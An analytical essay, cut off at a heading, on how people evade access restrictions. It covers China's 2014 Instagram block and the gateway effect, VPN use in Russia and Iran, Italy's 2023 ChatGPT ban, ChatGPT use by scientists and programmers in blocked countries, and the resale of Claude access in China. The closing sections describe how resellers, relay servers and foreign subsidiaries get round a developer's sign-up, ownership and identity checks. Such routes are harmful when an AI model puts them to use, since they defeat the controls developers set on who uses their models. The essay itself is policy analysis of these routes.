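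The roommate result is the weakest guide to AI. Knowledge of events spread slowly from the students who had learned of them to those who had never heard of them. But somebody who wants a restricted model's help already knows what to ask for, and a friend with an account can type in the request.

The students had also grown up without most of the sites the tool opened, and Yang has suggested that this is one reason they did not miss them. People react differently to blocks on services they already use.

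## Blocking a service people already use: Instagram in China, and Russia and Iran

On September 29, 2014, China blocked Instagram. Until then, anyone in the country could open it without a circumvention tool. Protests had begun in Hong Kong three days earlier, and the authorities reportedly feared that pictures of police using tear gas would reach the mainland. Unlike the Beijing students, Instagram's users knew what they had lost. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, who also wrote *Censored*, measured how many of them tried to regain access.

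### How many people followed Instagram over the firewall

Instagram users can tag a post with their location, and after the block a post tagged to mainland China almost certainly came through a VPN. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 posts tagged to mainland China in September and October 2014, from areas sampled at random in proportion to population. An average of 6,368 different people in their sample posted each day before the block and 3,376 after it, so 53% kept posting.

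Some of the 53% already had a VPN. Hobbs and Roberts cite earlier estimates that between 3% and 15% of Chinese internet users evaded the firewall. If the same was true of Instagram's users, and everyone with a VPN stayed, the share of the others who obtained one was between about 45% and 52%:

(53 − 15) ÷ (100 − 15) ≈ 45%

(53 − 3) ÷ (100 − 3) ≈ 52%

VPN apps rose in China's download rankings within a day. VPN Express was the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app there on September 28 and the sixth on September 29. Four of the ten most downloaded free productivity apps on September 29 were VPNs, up from none the day before.

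The 53% figure probably overstates the share of all Instagram users who stayed, because it covers only people who post publicly and share their location. They are likely to be keener than people who only look at pictures. Those who stayed had also received more likes and comments before the block than those who left.

Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people crossed the firewall to keep using Instagram. Nobody had published the number of Instagram users in China, so they relied on a survey figure for Facebook, which showed that about 5% of Chinese internet users used it despite the block. Instagram's app had been downloaded more than Facebook's.

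5% × 610.65 million internet users ≈ 30.5 million Instagram users

53% × 30.5 million ≈ 16 million

They then scaled up the sample to see whether it gave a similar number. They multiplied by 4 because the sample covered about a quarter of the population, by 40 because about one post in 40 carries a location, and by 30 because about one user in 30 posts on a given day:

3,376 × 4 × 40 × 30 ≈ 16 million

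The lower figure of 8 million assumes that one post in 20 carries a location. These assumptions are rough. The rate of one in 40 comes from Twitter. Hobbs and Roberts mention one in 30 as the posting rate that makes the two calculations agree, although a separate study of Instagram gave a similar rate. They add in a footnote that the sample may have reached only 15% of the population, which would raise both ends of the range by two-thirds. A comparison with Hong Kong suggests about 14 million mainland users, because after the block the mainland had almost six times as much Instagram use as Hong Kong, where police later counted 2.3 million users.

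Sixteen million people were still under 3% of China's internet users. In the adoption formula, about 5% of internet users wanted Instagram and about 53% of those got it, so demand was low and the block was a weak barrier.

### The gateway effect

People who get a VPN to keep using a newly blocked service also gain access to sites the censor blocked long ago. Hobbs and Roberts call this the gateway effect. On the day China blocked Instagram, the rate at which people in mainland China created Twitter accounts rose by more than 600%, and downloads of the Facebook and Twitter apps peaked.

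The gateway effect differs from the Streisand effect, in which censorship makes people curious or angry and more of them seek out the censored item. After French intelligence allegedly asked a Wikimedia site to remove part of an article, for example, the article became the site's most-viewed page. China's block on Instagram had no Streisand effect, because Instagram lost users. Use rose instead on Twitter, Facebook and the blocked pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia.

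The new Twitter users were more like ordinary Chinese internet users than existing users were. About 80% had set Chinese as their language, compared with 39% of existing users on the mainland, and the first accounts they followed mostly belonged to entertainers and athletes. On their first day they showed little interest in Hong Kong politics, but by the second they mentioned it about as often as existing users did. Views of blocked Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, though these counts include readers worldwide.

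The protests themselves probably did not cause the surge. Twitter use barely changed on the mainland during their first two days, and it did not jump in Hong Kong, where people had the most reason to follow the protests.

Some of the new users stayed interested in politics. When the dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, the number of people mentioning him on Twitter was about three times as high among those who had joined in the week after the block as among those who had joined in an average week before it. Sign-ups had risen about sixfold, so each new user was about half as likely as a typical one to mention him. Chen and Yang similarly found that few students given free access used it to read foreign news. A gateway effect can still matter to a censor because it brings in so many people at once.

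### Why so few people in China used Twitter

Like *Censored*, the same paper compares Twitter use in Hong Kong and mainland China, and the result seems to point the other way. Twitter users were about 65 times as common among internet users in Hong Kong as on the mainland, where the state had blocked the site since 2009. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that 160,000 people tweeted from the mainland each day, or 0.026% of its internet users, compared with 90,000 in Hong Kong, or 1.7%. (*Censored* gives 0.2% for the mainland, which would make the gap eight or nine times, but the paper's counts work out at 0.026%.)

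The 53% is a share of people who already used Instagram, while the Hong Kong comparison covers all internet users, including the great majority on the mainland who had never had a Twitter account. This difference helps explain why the firewall looks almost completely effective in the Hong Kong comparison, even though about half of Instagram's users got past the block.

Part of the Twitter gap probably has nothing to do with the block. If the mainland had nearly six times as much Instagram use as Hong Kong after the mainland blocked Instagram, it must have had about eleven times as much before. The mainland had 116 times as many internet users, so people online in Hong Kong were about ten times as likely to use Instagram when neither place blocked it. If there was a similar difference for Twitter before the block, the firewall and everything that developed behind it would account for a factor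 of about six, which is still a large effect.

Habit explains much of the rest. Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect mainly when a block is sudden enough to disrupt habits, the lost service has no good substitute, and people run little risk of punishment for getting round the block. The 2014 Instagram block met all three conditions. People lost access within a day, some of them mid-conversation, and China had no clear equivalent. Twitter, by contrast, had a substitute in Sina Weibo.

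China cut off Google gradually, slowing the site from 2010 and blocking it outright only in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts think this may have been a way to wean people off Google without giving them a reason to get a VPN on any particular day.

The 53% figure also covers only the first month. From November 2014 people in China reported growing trouble with their VPNs, and in January 2015 the state reportedly upgraded the firewall. Hobbs and Roberts can't tell whether this was a response to the Instagram users, but it probably pushed some of them back behind the firewall.

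### Russia since 2022

*Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making* (Kolomychenko, 2026) recounts that Russia began systematic online censorship in 2012, and that for ten years few people bothered to get round it. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the authorities began to restrict platforms that very many Russians used, including Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. Russians installed VPN apps ten times as often that year as in 2021, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

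Instagram kept a larger share of its users in Russia than in China, at least at first. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found in late March 2022, just after the ban, that 23% of Russians used it, compared with 34% a year earlier. That is about two-thirds of the earlier audience, although some respondents may already have been giving it up. Many also moved to services that were still open. The share using VK, a Russian social network, rose by 21 percentage points over the same year.

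Several pollsters that don't sell VPNs have since asked Russians about them. Levada Center's *Problems with access to Internet resources and using VPN* reports home interviews from March 2025. *Worse than drones* (Svetlov and Koneva, 2026) gives results from ExtremeScan, an independent survey project. The Anti-Corruption Foundation (ACF, 2026), founded by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, ran a phone survey, and Kolomychenko cites the independent company Russian Field.

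| Poll | Who answered | Share using a VPN |
|---|---|---|
| Levada Center, March 2025 | 1,615 adults, interviewed at home | 36% (20% regularly, 16% sometimes) |
| ExtremeScan, February–March 2026 | Internet users in a national sample of about 1,600 | 36% (27% in September 2025) |
| ACF, March 2026 | National sample, by phone | 40% (13% regularly, 27% occasionally) |
| Russian Field, April 2026 | Russians aged 18 to 45 | Over 50% |

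Some people probably hid their VPN use from the pollsters. By 2026 Russia had banned VPN advertising and made VPN use an aggravating circumstance in some crimes, and officials were considering fines for users. In ACF's survey, 5% declined to answer, and if all of them were users, the total would be 45%. ACF campaigns against the government and has an interest in a high figure, but its result is close to the others.

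VPN use for work or privacy has the opposite effect, making the figures too high as a measure of circumvention, as in the GlobalWebIndex surveys. Changes over time are a better guide, because these motives are unlikely to shift much within a year. Levada's figure rose 13 points in the year to March 2025, and ExtremeScan's rose 9 points in the six months when the authorities tightened restrictions on Telegram and WhatsApp.

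Pollsters disagree on the level. ExtremeScan's 27% of internet users in September 2025 is lower than Levada's 36% of all adults six months earlier, so the method or wording evidently matters. Russia.Post's *The Kremlin Faces Mass Pushback on Campaign to Block Telegram* (2026) attributes to Levada a share that has levelled off at about 20%, but CEPA reports that surveys by Levada and two other independent pollsters put the share just below 45%. The 20% may refer to regular users, who made up exactly that share in March 2025.

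Probably 30–45% of Russian adults use a VPN at least occasionally. Even the share who use one regularly, 13–20%, is higher than China's single-digit rate. The difference remains among people who knew of the tools. About half of the Russians who had heard of VPNs used one, according to both Levada and ACF, but only about one in six of the urban Chinese who knew in 2015 that people could get past the firewall had ever done so.

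Download counts are less useful, although they show when demand jumped. Russians downloaded VPN apps from Google's store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as often as a year earlier, according to Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026). But many people keep several VPNs as backups, and a marketer interviewed for The Moscow Times' *As Kremlin Cuts Off the Internet, VPNs Become a Way of Life* (2026) said she usually had to download a new one every six months, when the old one stopped working.

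### What happened to Telegram

Russians found Telegram, a messaging app that also carries news channels, unusually hard to give up, and partial restrictions barely reduced its use. Levada polled Russians between March 18 and 26, 2026, when up to 80% of attempts to open the app failed. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly half of Russians continue to use Telegram for news despite blocks* (2026), 49% still read its channels at least once a week, compared with 53% a year earlier.

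According to OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), the government blocked Telegram almost completely in the first half of April. By July only 13% of Russians named Telegram channels as a source of news, down 15 points from February, according to Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026). Telegram had kept slightly less than half of that audience, a similar share to what Instagram kept in China. The 49% and the 13% come from different questions, so only the fall from February to July fairly measures the loss.

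Meanwhile the state was pushing a replacement, Max, a messenger that complies with all Russian laws. The share of Russians using it rose from 6% to 42% in six months, according to Russia.Post, as the authorities forced neighbourhood, school and university groups to move their chats there. By July as many people got news from Max channels as from Telegram channels. Many Russians had joined Max under pressure, but once their neighbours and their children's teachers were there, they needed Telegram less.

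Russia's high circumvention rate is also partly due to the availability of VPNs. Emigrant Russian programmers built VPNs specifically to defeat the country's censors, and the newer ones disguise their traffic as ordinary encrypted web browsing. The authorities didn't seriously crack down on VPNs until 2025, after tens of millions of people had learned to use them. The rate might have been much lower if they had done so before blocking Instagram, so the Russian figures don't isolate the effect of losing a valued service.

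Russia is still trying to block VPNs. Half of ACF's respondents had trouble with a VPN, and in two-thirds of those cases the service stopped working and they had to find another. Ten services reported tighter restrictions in a single week after the parliamentary elections of September 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026).

The authorities also shut off mobile internet, which is a cruder method. Svetlov and Koneva count about 37,000 hours of such outages in 2025. In most regions, a few dozen government-approved sites stay available during an outage. An ordinary VPN is little use then, because the phone cannot reach the VPN's server. Allowing only a short list of sites closes nearly all the routes around the block at once, so the censor doesn't have to find each one, as it does when it blocks sites individually. But the outages cut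 off everyone, including taxi drivers and small businesses.

### Iran

Iran began a similar struggle over Telegram earlier, in the second half of the 2010s. Re: Russia, a site that analyzes Russian politics, judges that the Iranian authorities failed because VPNs spread on a mass scale, mainly so that people could reach Telegram, and that Russia began to follow the same course in 2022. Iran is a second example of the general public adopting VPNs to reach a popular service, but the evidence is thinner than for Russia and does not give a reliable adoption rate to compare with the others.

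### A model withdrawn and a model never offered

Circumvention is not always as rare as it is in China. When a state takes away a service people value and nothing replaces it, the rate rises and can reach a third of the population or more. A developer or government that restricts an AI model could see either low or high circumvention, depending largely on whether the people it shuts out have already used the model.

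Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to approved organisations, so the public never got used to using it. This makes it more like Twitter in China than like Instagram there. Customers who lost Fable 5 to the US export controls in June 2026 were closer to Instagram's users, who also abruptly lost a service they were already using. But a VPN could not help the Fable 5 customers, because Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone. Instagram's users could carry on only because Instagram was still running elsewhere and accepted them.

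AI models are also easier to replace than social networks. People who left Instagram lost contact with friends and followers who were not on any other app, while people who lose access to a chatbot can ask another one the same question. For everyday tasks, the share of users who try to keep a particular model may well be much lower than 53%. It would be higher among people who need that specific model and firms that have built products around it.

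A gateway effect is possible with AI too. Someone who finds an unofficial reseller to keep using a harmless chatbot has also found a supplier of other models, and ordinary customers could keep the seller in business for the few with worse purposes. The effect would be weaker than with the firewall, where one VPN opened every blocked site, because each AI company runs its own checks. Resellers that offer several companies' models would restore some of the effect.

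If this reasoning is right, restricting a model from the start should provoke less evasion than restricting it after release. Banning a popular general-purpose model should also provoke more evasion than banning a specialised one. ChatGPT already had many users in Italy when the country abruptly banned it in 2023.

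## ChatGPT where it was banned or not offered

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, four months after its release. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI responded to the concerns, and Italians regained access on April 28. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues write in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the ban came without warning, much like China's block on Instagram. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran.

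Researchers have studied ChatGPT use both where it was banned and where it was not offered, mostly with data from 2022 to 2024. ChatGPT had few rivals for much of that time, and OpenAI at first checked little more than a new user's network address and phone number. The results therefore show how people responded to a weak barrier around a popular model, and people may respond differently to today's models and identity checks.

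### Italy's four-week ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, to look for effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, subtracting the change among the Austrian and French users from the change among the Italian users over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. What remains is the effect of the ban, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

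They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. The 50% is the fall in the chance that a programmer who listed an employer or other organisation published a release (a finished version of a program that others can download) on a given day. That chance averaged 2.4%, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so roughly a dozen fewer people published a release each day. The ban had no detectable effect on the same programmers' total activity, or on those who listed no organisation.

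*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced this paper, does not report the 50% fall. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison countries and compares four working days before the ban with four after. The ban had no significant effect on how much code Italians produced, although they were about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day. Programmers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's code often contained errors that less experienced programmers struggled to find, or that the chatbot distracted them.

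Both papers contain the same evidence of circumvention. On Monday, April 3, the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points above the level that Kreitmeir and Raschky predicted from other EU countries. The rise faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Google scales these figures separately for each country and period, so the points are not percentages of all searches. Tor is a network that hides users' addresses by relaying their traffic through several servers. The number of people using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder for firewalls to recognise, rose by about 10% over the week, while the number using Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed.

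These figures do not show how many of Italy's ChatGPT users regained access. Some people who searched for a VPN may never have installed one, and people who already had one did not need to search. In 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky interpreted the recovery in output as a sign that programmers had got around the ban within days. The later results weaken that interpretation, because overall output barely fell. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that OpenAI helped to develop, also stayed available during the ban, so many programmers may not have needed a workaround.

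The gain among newer programmers is more informative. If it is real, some of them must have stopped using ChatGPT for at least a couple of days, so the ban reduced use. The gain then shrank, as one would expect if they were returning to ChatGPT. But the study ended just before Easter, three weeks before the ban did.

Companies probably found the ban harder to get round than individuals did. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, which would confine the workaround mainly to private computers. Investors seem to have expected Italian companies to suffer. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary by the investment company Mirova of a paper by Bertomeu and colleagues, reports that shares in Italian firms with high exposure to generative AI did about 8.7% worse during the ban than those of matched European firms. Share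 prices reflect investors' fears, including fears of further regulation, so they are only indirect evidence of use.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) found in *Where there's a will there's a way* that scientists in countries where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT used it more than scientists elsewhere. If the block had worked, they should have used it much less. The details below come from the 2024 preprint. *Quantitative Science Studies* published the paper in 2025, and the published abstract gives the same main figures.

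Bao and colleagues could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they inferred its use from the wording of scientific abstracts. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. In tests on other abstracts, the classifier wrongly flagged 2–4% of the human-written ones and missed 4–7% of the polished ones.

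They then applied it to preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before or without publishing them in a journal. The sample included 233,997 from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, and 106,357 from arXiv, mostly in computer science, physics and mathematics. By August 2023, about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT use.

The abstract describes use as "7.7% higher" in countries without legal access. This must mean percentage points, because the statistical analysis found gaps of 7.9 points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points on arXiv. The relative difference could be much larger. In August 2023 the classifier flagged 22.3% of preprints from China, twice the 11.1% in countries with legal access. The result mainly reflects use by Chinese scientists, since more than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China and nearly all the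 rest came from Russia and Iran.

| | bioRxiv and medRxiv | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before ChatGPT's release, countries without access | 2.35% | 2.77% |
| Flagged before ChatGPT's release, countries with access | 2.01% | 4.45% |
| Gap from November 30, 2022 to February 5, 2023 | 0.0 points | −2.1 points |
| Gap from November 30, 2022 to March 2024 | +7.9 points | +2.2 points |

A positive gap means higher use in countries without access. Bao and colleagues analysed the first ten weeks separately because ChatGPT was then the only major chatbot open to the public. They found no significant gap in those weeks and took this as a sign that the restrictions had not substantially reduced use. But hardly any scientists were using ChatGPT yet. In biology and medicine, the classifier flagged about as many preprints in those weeks as it had wrongly flagged before ChatGPT existed. The early figures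 are therefore weak evidence on whether the restrictions reduced use.

On arXiv, the classifier's false-alarm rate was about 1.7 points higher in countries with access. Subtracting the extra false alarms is only a rough correction, but it nearly removes the early deficit and raises the later gap from 2.2 points to about 3.9.

### Whether higher use means that the restriction failed

Bao and colleagues conclude that geographic restrictions on ChatGPT appear ineffective in science and perhaps in other fields. Their data show that ChatGPT use was not rare despite the restrictions. But a restriction can greatly reduce use and still leave it higher than in countries where fewer people want the product. Nobody observed how many Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without the block, so the amount of use it prevented is unknown.

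Bao and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Scientists in all of them should gain from help with English, so demand should be similar. Use was still 2.2 points higher where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. But a block is very unlikely to make scientists use a tool more. If the gap is real, scientists in the blocked countries must have wanted ChatGPT more than the others did, so demand was not similar. The comparison can't measure how much higher it was.

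The bypass rate among Chinese scientists who wanted ChatGPT depends on how many would have used it without the block, which is unknown. After allowing for false alarms, about 20% of Chinese preprints in August 2023 showed signs of ChatGPT. The bypass rate was 80% if 25% would have shown such signs without the block, but only a third if 60% would have. These two percentages are illustrative, but both are compatible with the results.

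Classifier errors could also have created some of the gap. False alarms before ChatGPT's release were similar in both groups of countries, so the classifier does not simply misclassify Chinese authors' English as ChatGPT's. The training data are a bigger concern, because Bao and colleagues wrote the polishing instructions themselves and acknowledge that their choice may have been unrepresentative or geographically biased. If Chinese scientists usually asked ChatGPT to rewrite whole abstracts while Americans asked it to fix a few sentences, the classifier would detect more of the Chinese users even if both groups used ChatGPT equally often.

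Estimates of AI use in science vary a lot with the method. *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)* reports signs of ChatGPT in about 1% of papers in ten journals published by MDPI, but its detector was worse at finding light edits than wholesale rewriting. Liang et al. (2025) estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers. The 12.6% figure is therefore uncertain, but the gap between countries would be wrong only if the errors differed between countries.

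AI use was also higher in China in a survey that did not rely on a classifier. The academic publisher Elsevier found that 39% of researchers and clinicians in China used AI for work, compared with 30% in the United States and 22% in India, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Some of the Chinese respondents may have been using Chinese products. Such products are unlikely to have had much effect on the preprint study's results for the period before the end of August 2023, when Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the Chinese public after months of invitation-only access.

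### Programmers show the opposite pattern

Programmers in China and Russia used AI less than programmers elsewhere. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) and applied it to code that programmers in six countries had posted on GitHub. The table shows their estimates for December 2024.

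| Country | Share of Python functions written by AI |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

The version that *Science* published in 2026 has almost the same figures. Wachs attributes the lag in China and Russia partly to barriers that governments and AI companies had put up, though he adds that VPN workarounds existed, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. If Chinese programmers had otherwise used AI as much as Indian ones, the barriers would have cut their use by nearly half:

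11.7% ÷ 21.6% ≈ 54%

With the United States as the benchmark, Chinese use was about 39% of what it would otherwise have been. Neither country is a precise guide to Chinese demand. Some of the AI-written code in China presumably came from Chinese models, which would make the share from American models even lower. Daniotti and colleagues warn that their GitHub data may misrepresent China because many Chinese programmers use a domestic site called Gitee.

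An earlier study of programmers also suggests that the barriers limited use of ChatGPT. Stack Overflow, the leading website where programmers answer each other's questions, received far fewer posts after ChatGPT appeared, because people could ask the chatbot instead. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared it with its Russian version, a similar Chinese site called Segmentfault, and two mathematics sites, whose questions ChatGPT answered badly at the time. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% relative to the other four sites, and the gap reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. If Russian and Chinese programmers had taken up ChatGPT as quickly as everyone else, their own sites should have declined similarly. But the estimate combines all four comparison sites, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the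 access barriers.

The studies of scientists and programmers may both be right, because they measure different things. An abstract counts as ChatGPT-assisted if somebody used the chatbot on it once, which takes a few minutes per paper. Daniotti and colleagues measured how much of a country's code AI wrote, and a high share requires programmers to use it all day. An unreliable VPN or a borrowed account is adequate for working on an abstract but inconvenient for constant use. Daniotti and colleagues also suggest that sanctions affect coding inside firms more than individuals, which fits the rules against VPNs that Kreitmeir and Raschky mention. If this explanation is right, the difficulty of getting access deterred heavy use of American AI models more than occasional use.

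### After DeepSeek

Microsoft publishes the broadest recent estimates of AI use by country. They are based on anonymised data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in access to computers and phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *AI Diffusion Technical Report*, 2025). Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people and 31.3% of Americans used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The estimates are weakest for the countries most relevant here, because coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026).

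Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* also finds that adoption of DeepSeek, a Chinese company's free chatbot whose model anyone can download, is strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. The Decoder reports that Microsoft puts DeepSeek's market share in China at 89%, which leaves at most 11% for everything else, including ChatGPT and other Chinese chatbots. Microsoft's figure may miss some VPN users in China because they appear to be abroad.

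Most people in blocked countries no longer seem to need American chatbots for ordinary purposes. The high use that Bao and colleagues found among Chinese scientists in 2023 may have been partly temporary, since a scientist who wants an abstract polished in 2026 can use DeepSeek.

### How closely scientists resemble people who seek a restricted model

Scientists are a better guide than average internet users to the specialists who would seek out an advanced AI model. They know what they want and can judge whether the tool provides it. They are highly educated and have colleagues who can pass on an account or explain how to get one. Publishing in English matters to their careers, so they have a reason to put up with some trouble. Bao and colleagues warn that scientists may be more skilled or more motivated to find workarounds than people in other jobs, so their result is a poor forecast for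 the general public.

Scientists also work in groups, and one co-author with an account can polish the abstract for everyone. The share of papers that show signs of ChatGPT can therefore be much higher than the share of scientists who have access. Suppose that every paper has five authors, that access is spread among them at random, and that anyone who has it uses it. Then 4.4% of scientists would be enough to produce 20% of papers with signs of ChatGPT:

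1 − (1 − 0.044)⁵ ≈ 20%

Access is probably concentrated in certain laboratories, and the person who writes the abstract is more likely to have sought it, so the true share of scientists may be well above 4.4%. But the calculation shows that a high rate among papers is compatible with only a single-digit percentage of people in China crossing the firewall. Similarly, a large share of the companies or criminal groups that wanted a restricted model could get it even if few individuals could, since each group needs only one member with access.

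In other ways, scientists had an easier task than such a group would have. A request to polish an abstract looks like millions of others, so OpenAI had little reason to notice it, whereas someone planning a cyberattack has to send requests that the developer watches for. Scientists also needed ChatGPT only briefly, and evidence from programmers suggests that barriers hinder sustained use more than brief use. OpenAI let almost anyone in a permitted country open an account, so there were many accounts to borrow or buy.

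Bao and colleagues attribute the high use in China largely to sellers, who soon after ChatGPT's launch were offering approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through proxy servers. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about fifty organisations, so such sellers had no public accounts to buy.

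## The resale of Claude access in China

Anthropic sells its ordinary Claude models to the public in most of the world, so anyone who wants to supply them to China can buy plenty of accounts. The fullest descriptions of the trade come from Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. *How to Use Banned US Models in China* (2025) covers sales on the shopping site Taobao, and *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) covers the unofficial resellers that people in China call transfer stations. A transfer station runs a server outside China that forwards each customer's request to Anthropic under the station's own account and sends back the answer. The customer pays in renminbi through WeChat or Alipay and needs neither a VPN nor a foreign bank card.

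Many programmers in China want Claude even though Chinese companies such as DeepSeek offer capable models. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, a June 2026 WIRED article, quotes Qian's estimate that Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones, with an obvious gap in coding. Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED they preferred Claude for writing code.

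### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's first controls apply at sign-up. China is not on its list of supported countries, and a new customer needs a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. Most people in China lack at least one of these.

In September 2025 Anthropic added the rule against companies more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported regions. Its main reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate, and that such companies could use Claude to build military applications or train competing models. Qian wrote that the rule closed the loophole that had let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms keep their access.

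Anthropic's ownership rule seems not to have closed the loophole in practice. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, people familiar with the matter said that the Chinese payments company Ant gave its staff corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that Ant and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, allegedly also used cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. The rule works only if Anthropic finds out who owns a customer, and a cloud company that resells Claude knows its customers better than Anthropic does.

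Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026. Osawa wrote in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that the company had "quietly flourished in China" because businesses got round its restrictions, and that this might soon change. But Anthropic checks only some users, such as those whose accounts show signs of abuse. Qian says she still uses Claude from mainland China through a VPN and has not triggered the check.

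These measures do cause trouble for individuals. People in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account with a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign means of payment, but Claude users who take the same precautions often report that Anthropic suspended their accounts without warning. Transfer stations became popular partly because the reseller loses the account when this happens, and the customer may not notice.

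### Who sells and who buys

In spring 2025 Qian found that many of the Taobao sellers had long experience topping up game accounts, unlocking foreign subscriptions at a discount and helping customers get round regional limits, and now sold American AI models in the same way. One shop, open for seven years, sold only Claude, in listings disguised as rings and necklaces. The most popular Claude seller had made more than 50,000 sales. Judging by the reviews, many buyers were computing students, some of whom credited Claude with getting them through their courses.

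By 2026 the customers also included university professors, hobbyists, companies that sent their internal work through a transfer station, and developers who had built Claude into their own products. Some customers were resellers who bought access in bulk and sold it in small packages on Taobao.

Resold access to Claude is often much cheaper than buying from Anthropic. A monthly Claude Pro subscription cost $20 from Anthropic. On Taobao, an official account with a VPN included cost about $27, but access to the same tier through a seller's own website cost about $9. Transfer stations charge by the token, the small unit of text AI companies use to bill software developers. They typically charge one renminbi for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic, a discount of 86% at about 7.2 renminbi to the dollar. Qian gives a range of 70–90%. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering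 Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 resellers and found median discounts of 94–98% among the ten cheapest. The article was published by Vectoral, a company that works on this kind of fraud and so has an interest in making the problem look large.

Chinese developers explain the low prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals". First, resellers get access cheaply through free trial credit, educational discounts, or flat-rate subscriptions that they divide among many customers. Some accounts come from stolen credit cards. Second, resellers can supply a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered, or bill for more tokens than necessary. Third, they can record everything their customers send and receive, and sell the records.

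The discounts set this trade apart from the tools people use to bypass internet censorship. Even a cheap "airport" subscription adds a few dollars to the cost of reading a foreign website that is otherwise free. A transfer station usually costs less than the official service, so customers who can find one save money by bypassing the restriction. Some customers come for the discount and would do so even if Anthropic sold to China, so the number of people who use resellers isn't the same as the number who would otherwise be shut out.

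### Why suspending one seller does not close the market

The trade has three layers. Suppliers at the top provide accounts, phone numbers and means of payment, transfer stations are in the middle, and customers and small resellers are at the bottom. Qian stresses that most participants run only one or two links in the chain and never deal with the others directly.

When Anthropic suspends a transfer station's accounts, the suppliers still have other accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude. The station can buy replacements, or a rival can take over its customers. Qian writes that a replacement can be running within hours. In a column for ZDNet Korea, 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, mentions traders whose whole business is to replace blocked accounts within a day. (The columnist helps to market the products of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic has accused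 of running such a reseller, and says so.)

Opening a transfer station also takes little skill, because the software is free. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that all but 58 of the first 10,867 such servers that the security company Team Cymru identified in 2026 ran one of two programs that the same developer had published on GitHub. Some resellers have responded to tighter controls by setting up companies abroad that sign corporate contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service, according to *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (IANS, 2026).

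### What the buyers get

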